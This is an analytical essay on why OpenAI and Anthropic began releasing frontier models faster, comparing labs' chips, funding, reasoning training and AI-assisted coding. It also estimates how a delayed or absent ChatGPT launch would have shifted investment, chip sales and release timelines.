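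Distillation also does not explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took the lead in June 2024. Amodei denied rumours that Anthropic had used a larger model in training it. He described it as a mid-sized model that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He said it was trained nine to 12 months before his January 2025 essay, or roughly between January and April 2024, so Anthropic released it within about five months of training it.

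Better training methods helped a mid-sized model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price to users. Amodei guessed that new methods were cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 100-day training run would take 25 days a year later on the same chips. But he wrote that companies put all such savings into training smarter models. More efficient methods, like extra chips, speed up releases only if a lab chooses to use them for that.

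### How the method spread

Anthropic took up reasoning training partly in response to OpenAI. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters (republished by Inside Retail). Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and from then on the company set new high scores more often.

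This account is better evidence than anything reported from 2023 that competition changed how a lab develops models. A manager moved staff because of a rival's success, and a new kind of model followed within months. The account doesn't show how much competition sped up Anthropic's adoption of the method, or how much reasoning research the company was already doing. A lab with no rivals would also have had good reason to adopt a cheap method that worked.

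Other labs could easily copy reasoning training at first. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, but other labs could see from o1's results that the approach worked. DeepSeek then published its method in January 2025. Amodei wrote that several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models if they started with a strong pre-trained model, but that this would end as the training became more expensive. He was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but the low cost of R1's training supports his claim. In February, RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also said that companies were rapidly adopting the method.

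When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it announced that it was moving to "more frequent model updates", according to a draft of the company's post quoted in *Anthropic’s new Claude 4 AI models can reason over many steps*. Anthropic said this would bring improvements to customers faster. *Anthropic’s Claude 4 AI models are better at coding and reasoning* linked the change to competition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. About two weeks later, Patel and AJ wrote that they expected more Claude updates because of the new training method. The two explanations are compatible, since the method made frequent updates cheaper and competition gave Anthropic a reason to release them.

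Competition also seems to have affected how OpenAI used the method. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as "a big disaster". That would help explain why OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5.

OpenAI began its research on reasoning before this rivalry became so intense. Lightman gave his interview soon after o1's release, so he joined OpenAI around the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out.

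## What differences between labs reveal

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all had reasoning models by early 2025, but over the following year only OpenAI and Anthropic clearly began releasing models more often. Differences like this provide a rough natural experiment, in which labs' circumstances vary without a researcher controlling them. For example, chips can't be sufficient on their own if a lab with plenty of them didn't speed up, and they can't be necessary if a lab sped up without them.

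SwiftAlerts made such a comparison of five labs in June 2026 and found that two, OpenAI and Anthropic, were speeding up. With so few labs, an irrelevant trait can easily match the result. For example, these two are also the only ones of the five with headquarters in San Francisco. There are ten ways to pick two labs from five, so a random trait shared by exactly two labs has a one in ten chance of matching the two that sped up. Anyone who checks ten such traits has about a 65% chance of finding at least one match.

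The labs also affect each other. In one week that June, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind today's language models, joined OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. A move like Jumper's could speed up one lab and slow down the other.

### The June 2026 comparison

SwiftAlerts tested Mollick's claim that releases were speeding up at Anthropic and OpenAI "but not for any other labs". It found that Anthropic's yearly release rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled. Google's had stayed flat until the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta had stopped releasing frontier models.

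The table shows SwiftAlerts' counts alongside Epoch AI's estimates of computing power and a much looser count from LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which includes small and specialised versions.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Major releases, year to June 2026 | All releases, 180 days to early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 5 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 6 | 16 |
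| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million | 4 | 18 |
| Meta | Part of the company's 2.3 million | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | Not published | 2 | 7 |

Google was closer to the two leaders than SwiftAlerts' conclusion suggests, with only one fewer major release than OpenAI in the year to June. By the same count, Google released four models between its first Gemini in December 2023 and mid-2025, or about two and a half a year, and then four in the next year. Its rate rose by more than half, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's roughly doubled over similar periods.

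By Epoch AI's scores, though, no model Google released between March and July 2026 beat February's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mollick wrote in *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that it had been a while since Google's last new model. Whether Google was speeding up that spring depends on whether you count models that didn't beat their predecessors.

The pattern then changed within five months. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, an average of 12 days apart, and Meta was releasing models again. But the Gemini 4 launches are weak evidence that Google had learned to build models faster, because all four models belong to one generation. They offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). If Google had launched them all on the same day, Segreto's rules would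 have counted a single release.

### Meta's missing year

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and its next frontier model, Muse Spark, a year later. It had huge advertising profits and strong rivals, and by the end of 2025 it owned more computing power than OpenAI rented.

Epoch AI cites outside estimates that in mid-2025 about half of that computing power ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. If that was still true at the end of the year, Meta had a little over a million H100-equivalents left for frontier AI. Anthropic released one new model after another with roughly the same number, so a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for Meta's pause.

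The more likely reason is that Llama 4 went badly and Meta started again. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In June Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recruited researchers with very large pay offers. Muse Spark came out about nine months after Meta set up the group.

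Competition probably lengthened this gap. Meta could have kept up its pace with small updates to Llama 4, but it would have gained little from an update that trailed rival models. Instead, it replaced the team, and the new team took most of a year to produce a model, however much money Meta spent.

Meta resumed releases fairly quickly after that. By August 2026 it had reached version 1.2 of Muse Spark, which it used in a new coding agent, according to The Sequence's *Google Rewires Its Brain and Meta Hires a Coding Swarm*. Meta's pause was therefore already over when Segreto and SwiftAlerts published their counts.

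Releases from Musk's xAI also don't seem to have depended mainly on chips. The lab had 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and then agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with about 300,000 of them. A lab that badly needed chips would be unlikely to rent nearly half of them to a rival. However, Anthropic was paying up to $15 billion a year, and xAI was building a much larger data centre at the same time.

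### DeepSeek and Moonshot under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese labs are the closest example of what happens when chips are scarce. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI publishes how many chips it has, but DeepSeek's stated cost of $5.576 million for training V3, the base model for R1, gives some idea. At $2 an hour, roughly the price of renting an H100 in 2024, that pays for 2.8 million chip-hours, or about two months on 2,000 chips. With the computing power it had at the end of 2024, OpenAI could in principle have done the same work in seven hours.

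That cost leaves out earlier research and experiments, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that later analyses questioned it. DeepSeek had more chips than one training run needs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited an unconfirmed report that it had about 50,000 chips from the H100's generation. Even if each matched an H100, DeepSeek would have had only about an eighth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2024.

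DeepSeek kept releasing models with this smaller supply, but it didn't speed up. (SwiftAlerts calls DeepSeek's pace quarterly, although its own count comes to two major releases a year.) This fits the idea that a lab needs a fast-growing stock of chips to keep shortening the time between releases. But DeepSeek also differed from the American leaders in other ways. It is the offshoot of a hedge fund, so it had no outside investors to impress.

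Moonshot trained a very large model despite export controls. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about four times as many as R1. The chip shortage was more visible after the launch, when Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers. Kimi K3 also wrote its answers at less than half the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, though its size may be part of the reason.

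Moonshot and DeepSeek have mostly followed the leaders. In mid-2026 Mollick put the best Chinese models six to 12 months behind the frontier. Following takes less computing than leading because a follower already knows which methods work and can train on answers from the leader's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

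*The Reaction of Financial Markets* explains why copying another model's answers has limits. Suppose a model that learned by imitation has a 1% chance of departing from the original's approach at each step of a task. Over 100 steps, its chance of departing at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. It has seen few examples of how to recover, so its mistakes accumulate. Moonshot must therefore have done much of the work on Kimi K3 itself, since the model performs well on long tasks.

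### Labs with money but no products

Some well-funded labs have chosen not to compete for customers. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and announced that his new company, Safe Superintelligence, would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. It had raised about $3 billion by the following spring. More recently, Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue AI that improves itself, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Another start-up, Discovery Loop, has money from venture capital firms and computing power from Google. It plans to use its automated research system to improve its own AI first.

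Investment doesn't lead to releases at labs that have no plans to sell a model. These labs would be a good test of whether competition for customers also speeds up development, but outsiders can't see how quickly their internal models improve.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Mollick explained the pattern of June 2026 by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to use their own AI to build its successors. According to SwiftAlerts, Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to write the software that trains and tests the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers use Codex in the same way. A better model would make the engineers faster, so the next one would arrive sooner.

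Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it also asked 130 research staff how much they got done with its Mythos Preview model compared with working without AI. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

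By Epoch AI's scores, the rate at which Anthropic's models improve rose from 14 points a year to 18 over roughly the same period, far less than a fourfold increase. Labs spend much of their time on work that faster coding doesn't shorten, such as waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes half of the work four times as fast and doesn't change the rest, development takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the old time. Even if that half took no time, the total would only halve, whereas the gaps between releases at OpenAI and Anthropic fell to about a third of their earlier length. To shorten them that much, AI would also have to help the same staff develop more models at once.

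AI might speed up the training runs too. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A frontier lab can't expect gains like that on its main training runs, because engineers have already tuned the code for those runs. FlashAttention-4, a program for one of the main calculations in a language model, reaches 71% of the rated speed of Nvidia's B200 chip, so further tuning could make that calculation at most 1.4 times as fast.

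Claude can also do some research by itself. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

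Most of the fall in OpenAI's gaps between releases came before its staff began to rely heavily on agents. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's internal data, the median researcher made limited use of agents at the start of 2026. Until June, agents together ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

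Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described the August figure as three days of work by agents for every day by a researcher. But the figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

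The timing fits Anthropic better. Its code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, just as the gaps between its releases were shrinking. But Anthropic launched both Claude Code and its first reasoning model in February 2025, so its record can't separate their effects.

Google fits Mollick's explanation least well. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, when Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's, and 50% by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Yet the gaps between Google's model releases widened in early 2026. The two companies may count AI-written code differently, and Google's coding tools may have been worse, since some DeepMind staff had permission to use Claude Code instead. A tool that finishes an engineer's lines can produce a lot of code, but it doesn't free the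 engineer to do other work the way an agent that works alone for hours does.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI helps it. In its October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, the lab said AI accounted for over 75% of its production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, though people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of changes, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported. Yet the lab found no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the lab credited Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But six weeks after the report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the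 head of DeepMind, told the Financial Times that AI was a major factor in both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and their faster launch schedule.

Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI's help may have kept up a pace of progress that would otherwise have slowed. Both sources also had something to gain. A lab has reason to play down self-improvement in a safety report because it worries regulators. Kavukcuoglu had reason to play it up because Google's parent company was planning to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's strategy chief, had called self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" for such spending, according to Efrati's *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*. The October account deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement.

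Google had made several other changes by then. Turing Post wrote in August that the company was spending heavily to catch up and had moved DeepMind researchers onto agents. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab that month, while co-founder Demis Hassabis moved to long-term research and strategy. The new management came too late to have developed Gemini 4 from scratch, but it may have decided how to space the launches.

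### Which causes look necessary and which sufficient

None of the causes looks sufficient. In the first half of 2026, Google had chips, money, reasoning training, close rivals and AI that wrote most of its new code, but still went more than five months without a new high score. Meta had most of the same advantages and went a year without a release. Both cases suggest that a lab also needs an effective team and method, and that replacing either takes months.

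More computing power is the cause most likely to have been necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both had rapidly growing supplies, and DeepSeek, which could not freely buy the best chips, did not speed up. Outside investment was necessary for OpenAI and Anthropic because they had no other way to pay for the chips, but Google and Meta could use their own profits. Reasoning training may be necessary too, since no lab has kept up a faster pace without it, but it can't explain why OpenAI pulled ahead of Google or DeepSeek, because all three used it. AI tools were not necessary for OpenAI's first big speed-up, in 2025, although they may be helping to sustain the current pace.

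The comparison can't show why OpenAI and Anthropic differed from the other labs. They had the coding agents that even some of Google's staff wanted to use, which supports Mollick's view. They also depended on outside investors and on selling models, while Google and Meta had advertising revenue and DeepSeek had a hedge fund's backing. A company with no other business loses the most when a rival's model is better, so competition would have put the most pressure on these two. Moonshot could help distinguish these explanations, because it needs investors and customers but has few chips and no lead in coding agents. If the gaps between its releases shrink as quickly as Anthropic's did, commercial pressure would look more important than AI tools.

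Comparing labs is also the wrong way to measure ChatGPT's effect on release speed. Every lab saw its success in the same few weeks, so if it made them all faster, the differences between them would look much the same as if it had changed nothing.

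## What a world without ChatGPT's launch would plausibly have looked like

Every AI lab was exposed to ChatGPT's launch at the same time, so there is no unexposed lab to compare the others with. Nobody can prove what would have happened if ChatGPT had not come out when it did. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had working chatbots by November 2022, which makes it much more plausible that a chatbot launch would have been delayed by months than by years.

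### Three different worlds

"A world without ChatGPT" can mean at least three things. OpenAI might have ignored the rumours about Anthropic and launched its assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, as planned. Or ChatGPT might have come out on 30 November 2022 without causing much excitement, which is roughly what OpenAI's staff expected. Or OpenAI might never have existed, in which case GPT-3 would not have existed either.

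If OpenAI had only skipped the November 2022 launch, little would have changed at first. GPT-4 would still have been trained, Claude and LaMDA would still have worked, Nvidia would still have been selling the H100, and Microsoft would still have been negotiating its $10 billion investment. If the public had also never become enthusiastic about chatbots, Google would not have declared its "code red". If OpenAI had never existed, other labs would not have had its models to match. An estimate of the delay in one of these scenarios is of little use for estimating the delay in the others.

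ChatGPT's launch changed when the public encountered technology that OpenAI already had. ChatGPT ran on an improved GPT-3, and developers could already pay to use similar models through OpenAI's programming interface. Most published estimates are about a different date, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Launching a product three months early might bring AGI forward by three months, by a week or not at all.

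### Estimates from weeks to years

The most detailed estimates come from 2023, when people worried about the dangers of AI argued about how much harm ChatGPT had done by speeding up AI development.

| Who made the estimate | What is missing from the imagined world | What arrives later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | ChatGPT's launch | AGI | 1–4 weeks |
| Christiano's critic | ChatGPT's launch | AGI | 8–16 weeks |
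| Holden Karnofsky | A launch three months early | Advanced AI | Three months at most |
| Karnofsky's critic | A launch three months early | Advanced AI | Three months at least |
| An online commenter | OpenAI's bet on large models and human feedback | A model as capable as ChatGPT's | 3–7 years |

Christiano helped to invent the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT, and a critic blamed that work for speeding up AI. The critic thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, mostly within Google and across the wider industry. To check this estimate, the critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that such totals varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation came from the success of particular products. By these guesses, the success of products accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion of variation,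 and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that.

Christiano at first rejected the $10 billion figure. He argued that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had underestimated language models, and that they would soon have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also suspected double counting. If ChatGPT, GPT-3, Microsoft's backing and Google's caution each get credit for a large share of AI investment, the shares may add up to more than the total.

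He later softened this second objection because independent influences partly cancel out, so their squares add up rather than their sizes. If investment typically differs from its average by $100 billion, 100 independent influences of $10 billion each could together produce that variation, since 100 × 10² = 100².

Once he understood how broadly the critic was defining AI investment, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by $10 billion, or 2% to 5%. He guessed that this could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. If progress were proportional to spending, a one-year increase of 2% to 5% would save 1 to 2.5 weeks, so he was assuming that progress grows less than proportionally with spending. Overall, he estimated that cancelling the launch would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

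The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mainly by arguing that the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly into AGI than most AI spending and so counted for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The critic added more time for the further investment that the $10 billion might attract, and for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between labs much fiercer.

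Christiano and his critic both had something at stake. Christiano was defending his own research, and the critic had spent two years warning that it would speed up commercial AI.

### Checking the estimates against later investment

For 2023, $200 billion to $500 billion looks reasonable as a broad total. Private AI investment and the capital spending of the largest technology companies came to about $258 billion that year, not counting the companies' research budgets. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay written after GPT-3 came out, put those budgets at about $20 billion a year each for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Adding them gives about $320 billion, though much of that total had nothing to do with AI.

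The $10 billion figure also looks about right for 2023. Funding for generative AI start-ups rose by about $19 billion that year, but Microsoft had been discussing $10 billion of that before ChatGPT came out. Investors would have provided some of the remaining $9 billion or so anyway after seeing GPT-4.

The $10 billion figure looks far too low for later years if ChatGPT's effect lasted. If the largest technology companies had kept increasing their capital spending by 28% a year, as they did between 2020 and 2022, they would spend about $427 billion in 2026. Forecasts for that year are about $300 billion higher. If ChatGPT caused even a tenth of the difference, it would account for about $30 billion in 2026 alone.

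But in a fast-growing industry, even a short delay involves a lot of money. Capital spending is growing by about 75% in 2026. If the whole boom had started 104 days later, the time between the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, spending in 2026 would be about $110 billion lower, but the companies would reach the same level of spending 104 days later. Christiano had suggested measuring ChatGPT's effect by how far forward it had moved investment, which works better than adding up dollars.

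### Whether three months can become more

Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, was responding to a critic who thought competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 early. The critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. Accounts of ChatGPT's launch partly support the claim about early releases, since rumours about Anthropic apparently hurried OpenAI into launching it, but GPT-4 came out on schedule.

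The critic argues that launching a product three months early brings advanced AI forward by at least three months, because the effects compound. Money and researchers arrive sooner, companies order chips sooner, and better AI helps build the next AI.

Karnofsky thought the effect would be smaller. Without the November launch, research would have continued, and the leading labs already had enough money to work at nearly full speed until March. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. Image generators such as Midjourney were also attracting investors. And if ChatGPT brought investment forward, it also brought forward attention from politicians, which might slow AI down.

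Karnofsky described two ways investment might respond. If public excitement after ChatGPT was so great that time was the only limit on how fast money could flow in, an earlier launch would bring all later investment forward. If investors respond mainly to how capable the best visible model is, GPT-4 would have attracted much the same money in March 2023 whether or not ChatGPT had come first. He expected the actual response to fall between these two.

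Some simple arithmetic supports his upper limit. Suppose AI improves at one rate before a boom and at a faster rate once the boom starts. Delaying the boom then delays any later milestone by:

delay of milestone = delay of boom × (1 − slower rate / faster rate)

Epoch AI's index of model ability rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. If the boom caused the whole difference, which is a very generous assumption, starting it 104 days later would have reduced progress by about 2.3 points. At the faster rate, labs would then reach a given score 59 days late.

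In the delayed world, the same boom begins 104 days later, but from a slightly better starting point because research continued in the meantime. Even with compounding, every later advance comes at most 104 days late if one advance leads to the next in the same way as before.

The critic is right only if the early launch led to a different boom, with more companies competing or less regulation. That is possible, since a start-up that raised money in the excitement of early 2023 might not have formed in a calmer year. But a boom that began with a stronger model could just as easily have attracted more competitors.

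### What Google would have done

Sundar Pichai said at a conference in 2025 that "in a different world", without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", as NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* reported. He added that the chatbot still had many problems in late 2022. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reported his argument that Google had more of a reputation to lose than OpenAI.

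In an April 2026 podcast, Sundar Pichai gave a more technical reason why Google held back its chatbot, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). He said LaMDA needed more training on human feedback and still gave answers that could be unsafe. Google could have fixed this within months, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained their chatbots on human feedback.

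Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and worked at Google before leaving to start the AI company Inflection, recalls in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* that his colleagues were divided over LaMDA. About half saw it as the future of search, while the other half thought it would never be safe and would damage Google's search business. "We were desperate to try and ship it," he said. Human-feedback training would not have settled the disagreement about search.

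Both men have reasons to tell the story this way. Pichai's version makes Google look careful rather than slow. Suleyman now runs AI at Microsoft, a competitor, and cites Google's timidity as one reason he left.

Google's behaviour after ChatGPT suggests that "a few months" was optimistic. According to a memo described by Fortune, Google told one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". A company about to launch a chatbot would already have had a team prioritizing it. Even under a "code red", Google took 16 weeks to release Bard, although it already had the model. Without the pressure from ChatGPT, Google probably wouldn't have released a chatbot before the second half of 2023.

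Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, has gone further than Pichai and said he would have kept AI in the lab for longer. This fits his preference for scientific research, and it lets him distance himself from a race in which his company is a leading competitor. But the decision might not have been his, because LaMDA came from a different part of Google.

Judging by these statements, Google would probably not have been first. OpenAI's assistant was due in March 2023, and no executive has claimed that Google had an earlier launch date.

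### If OpenAI had waited for GPT-4

OpenAI would most likely have launched a chat assistant with GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, and it would have been a hit. The chance of both is about 60%, as a rough judgement. OpenAI had finished training the model and had planned the launch, and several people described the plan within months. The main doubts are whether OpenAI would have kept to its schedule and whether the assistant would have been free.

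The table shows each later event delayed by the full 104 days. These dates are close to the latest plausible ones, because some of the work would have gone ahead anyway.

| Event | Actual date | 104 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Google declares a "code red" | December 2022 | March or April 2023 |
| Microsoft presents the Bing chatbot | 7 February 2023 | 22 May 2023 |
| Anthropic releases Claude | 14 March 2023 | 26 June 2023 |
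| Google opens Bard to the public | 21 March 2023 | 3 July 2023 |
| Google releases Gemini | 6 December 2023 | 19 March 2024 |
| Claude 3 Opus overtakes GPT-4 | 4 March 2024 | 16 June 2024 |
| OpenAI releases o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 25 December 2024 |

Microsoft might still have launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, since it already had GPT-4 and only needed to connect it to Bing. Bing, rather than ChatGPT, would then have introduced the public to chatbots, and Google would have declared its emergency that month. Anthropic would have had the same reason to hold Claude back until another company started the race, but it was already testing the model with partners in early 2023 and could have followed within weeks.

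Quartz also credits ChatGPT with setting off a rush among China's technology companies to build chatbots. GPT-4 would probably have set off the same rush a few months later.

Microsoft would probably still have invested in OpenAI, because the talks were already well advanced. Without ChatGPT's success, OpenAI would have had to explain why it had missed its revenue target, so it might have received less money or worse terms. But Microsoft's executives had seen GPT-4, and they feared depending on OpenAI, which gave them a reason to secure a larger share of it. Capital spending at the other big technology companies fell or barely grew in 2023, so a later ChatGPT launch could hardly have reduced it much that year.

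Chip orders would have been delayed more noticeably. If ChatGPT caused all of Nvidia's sales growth above the earlier trend, and that extra growth had come one quarter later, Nvidia would have sold about 820,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 instead of 1.1 million, or about 25% fewer. Labs would have received the remaining chips about three months late, or later if the shortage of advanced packaging had extended the delay. The actual drop would have been smaller, because the H100 itself caused some of the extra growth.

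Reasoning training depended less on the launch, because OpenAI had been working on it since before ChatGPT and the research needed people and chips rather than a popular product. A later launch might have helped the research a little, since serving ChatGPT's users took up chips that researchers could have used. Anthropic moved staff to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's results, so its timing would have followed OpenAI's.

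By 2026 the difference would have been hard to notice. At the rate the labs' release gaps shrank between 2025 and early 2026, a 104-day delay would leave OpenAI's average gap at about 40 days instead of 35, and Anthropic's at about 37 instead of 29. The actual gaps in 2024 were 103 and 116 days, so on this estimate nearly all of the speed-up since then would have happened without the November launch.

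The delay in this scenario would have been longer if a GPT-4 assistant had spread more slowly than ChatGPT did. GPT-4 cost more to run than the model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI ran out of capacity even with that cheaper model, so it might have charged for the assistant from the start. ChatGPT spread so fast partly because it was free. A paid assistant might have needed most of 2023 to reach as many people, which would have made the delay two or three quarters instead of one.

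### If another lab had launched first

There is perhaps a 15% chance that another company would have released the first popular chatbot. For that to happen, OpenAI would have had to fall behind schedule or keep its models mainly for developers and businesses. This is conceivable because, according to Forbes, OpenAI had already shelved the chatbot once.

Anthropic had the best model outside OpenAI but did not want to start a race. Its partners Quora and Notion, which were already trying out Claude in late 2022 or early 2023, might have started one by accident if either had built a popular product on it. Anthropic would then have had the chance in consumer AI that Amodei thinks it lost by waiting.

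Inflection had fewer reservations about releasing a chatbot. Suleyman started the company months before ChatGPT came out because he wanted to release a product like LaMDA. According to ITPro, it later raised $1.5 billion and built a cluster of 22,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips could have trained a model of GPT-4's size in about 27 days. But Inflection would have had more trouble raising that much before anyone had shown that the public wanted chatbots. Its chatbot also attracted far less attention than ChatGPT, and might have had the same modest reception if it had come first.

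If the first hit chatbot had come out in the summer or autumn of 2023, the race would have started six to nine months later in most respects. OpenAI could have responded quickly because it already had GPT-4, and in reality it needed less than two weeks to get a chatbot ready. Google would have acted much as it did, unless it had released the first hit. In that case it could have introduced chatbots slowly and protected its advertising business until OpenAI or Microsoft forced it to hurry.

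Investment and chip orders would also have gone to different companies. Anthropic or Inflection might have received money that went to OpenAI in 2023. If Google had led, more of the early demand would have been for its own chips, and Nvidia's surge would have been smaller. OpenAI would still have had its reasoning research, but less revenue and perhaps fewer chips to develop it. It would also still have had money from Microsoft's earlier investments and a good chance of more.

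With a delay of six to nine months, the average gap between model releases at OpenAI and Anthropic would be about 45 to 55 days in early 2026. That is close to their actual pace in 2025 and still about twice as fast as in 2024.

### If nobody had been very excited

The remaining 25% is the probability that companies release chatbots but people treat them as ordinary software. In that case, OpenAI sells GPT-4 to developers and companies, Google adds a writing assistant to its office programs, and no product reaches a hundred million people within months.

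The response to GPT-3 gives this scenario some support. GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor, yet according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the paper describing it met with "no fanfare and much scoffing". *Are we in an AI overhang?* estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, and argued that large technology companies could easily spend $1 billion on a model 100 times bigger. Even with GPT-3 as an example, no race to do so began for more than two years. Developers could also use the technology behind ChatGPT before November 2022, and it caused no sensation. A capable model therefore isn't always enough to start a race, because people also need an easy way to try it.

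Without ChatGPT's success, Google would not have declared an emergency and would have had less reason to merge its two AI groups in April 2023. According to NDTV, Pichai listed the merger and the start of Gemini among the steps Google took after ChatGPT. Google would still have trained new language models, probably in two separate groups that shared chips and staff poorly. Anthropic might have held Claude back for longer, or sold it quietly to companies.

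Venture capital firms would have invested less in generative AI, and the big technology companies would have had less reason to build data centres ahead of demand. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI is harder to predict. The company's fears about Google and OpenAI predated ChatGPT, but it had also wanted to see more revenue.

The largest effect would have been on chips. If Nvidia's sales of computing power had kept growing at the older rate of 2.3-fold a year, they would have been about 177,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2023, instead of the actual 450,000. Nvidia would have needed another 13 months to reach the actual figure. Because actual sales have grown roughly 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the lag would have increased to about 16 months by the end of 2025. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that only excitement over chatbots pushed sales above the old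 trend.

If the shortening of release gaps had been delayed by the same 16 months, the gaps would have averaged about 75 days at OpenAI and 80 at Anthropic in early 2026, more than twice their actual length. Reasoning training would probably have narrowed this difference, because it was cheap at first and OpenAI was already working on it. But labs under less pressure might have saved up the improvements for fewer, larger releases.

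*The ChatGPT Moment*, a 2026 essay, describes a more extreme version of this world, in which AI improves more slowly and companies build fewer data centres. Employers, insurers and security agencies use AI to judge people who have never tried it. Other kinds of AI receive more research money because language models receive less. The essay predicts that some public breakthrough would come eventually, "possibly much later".

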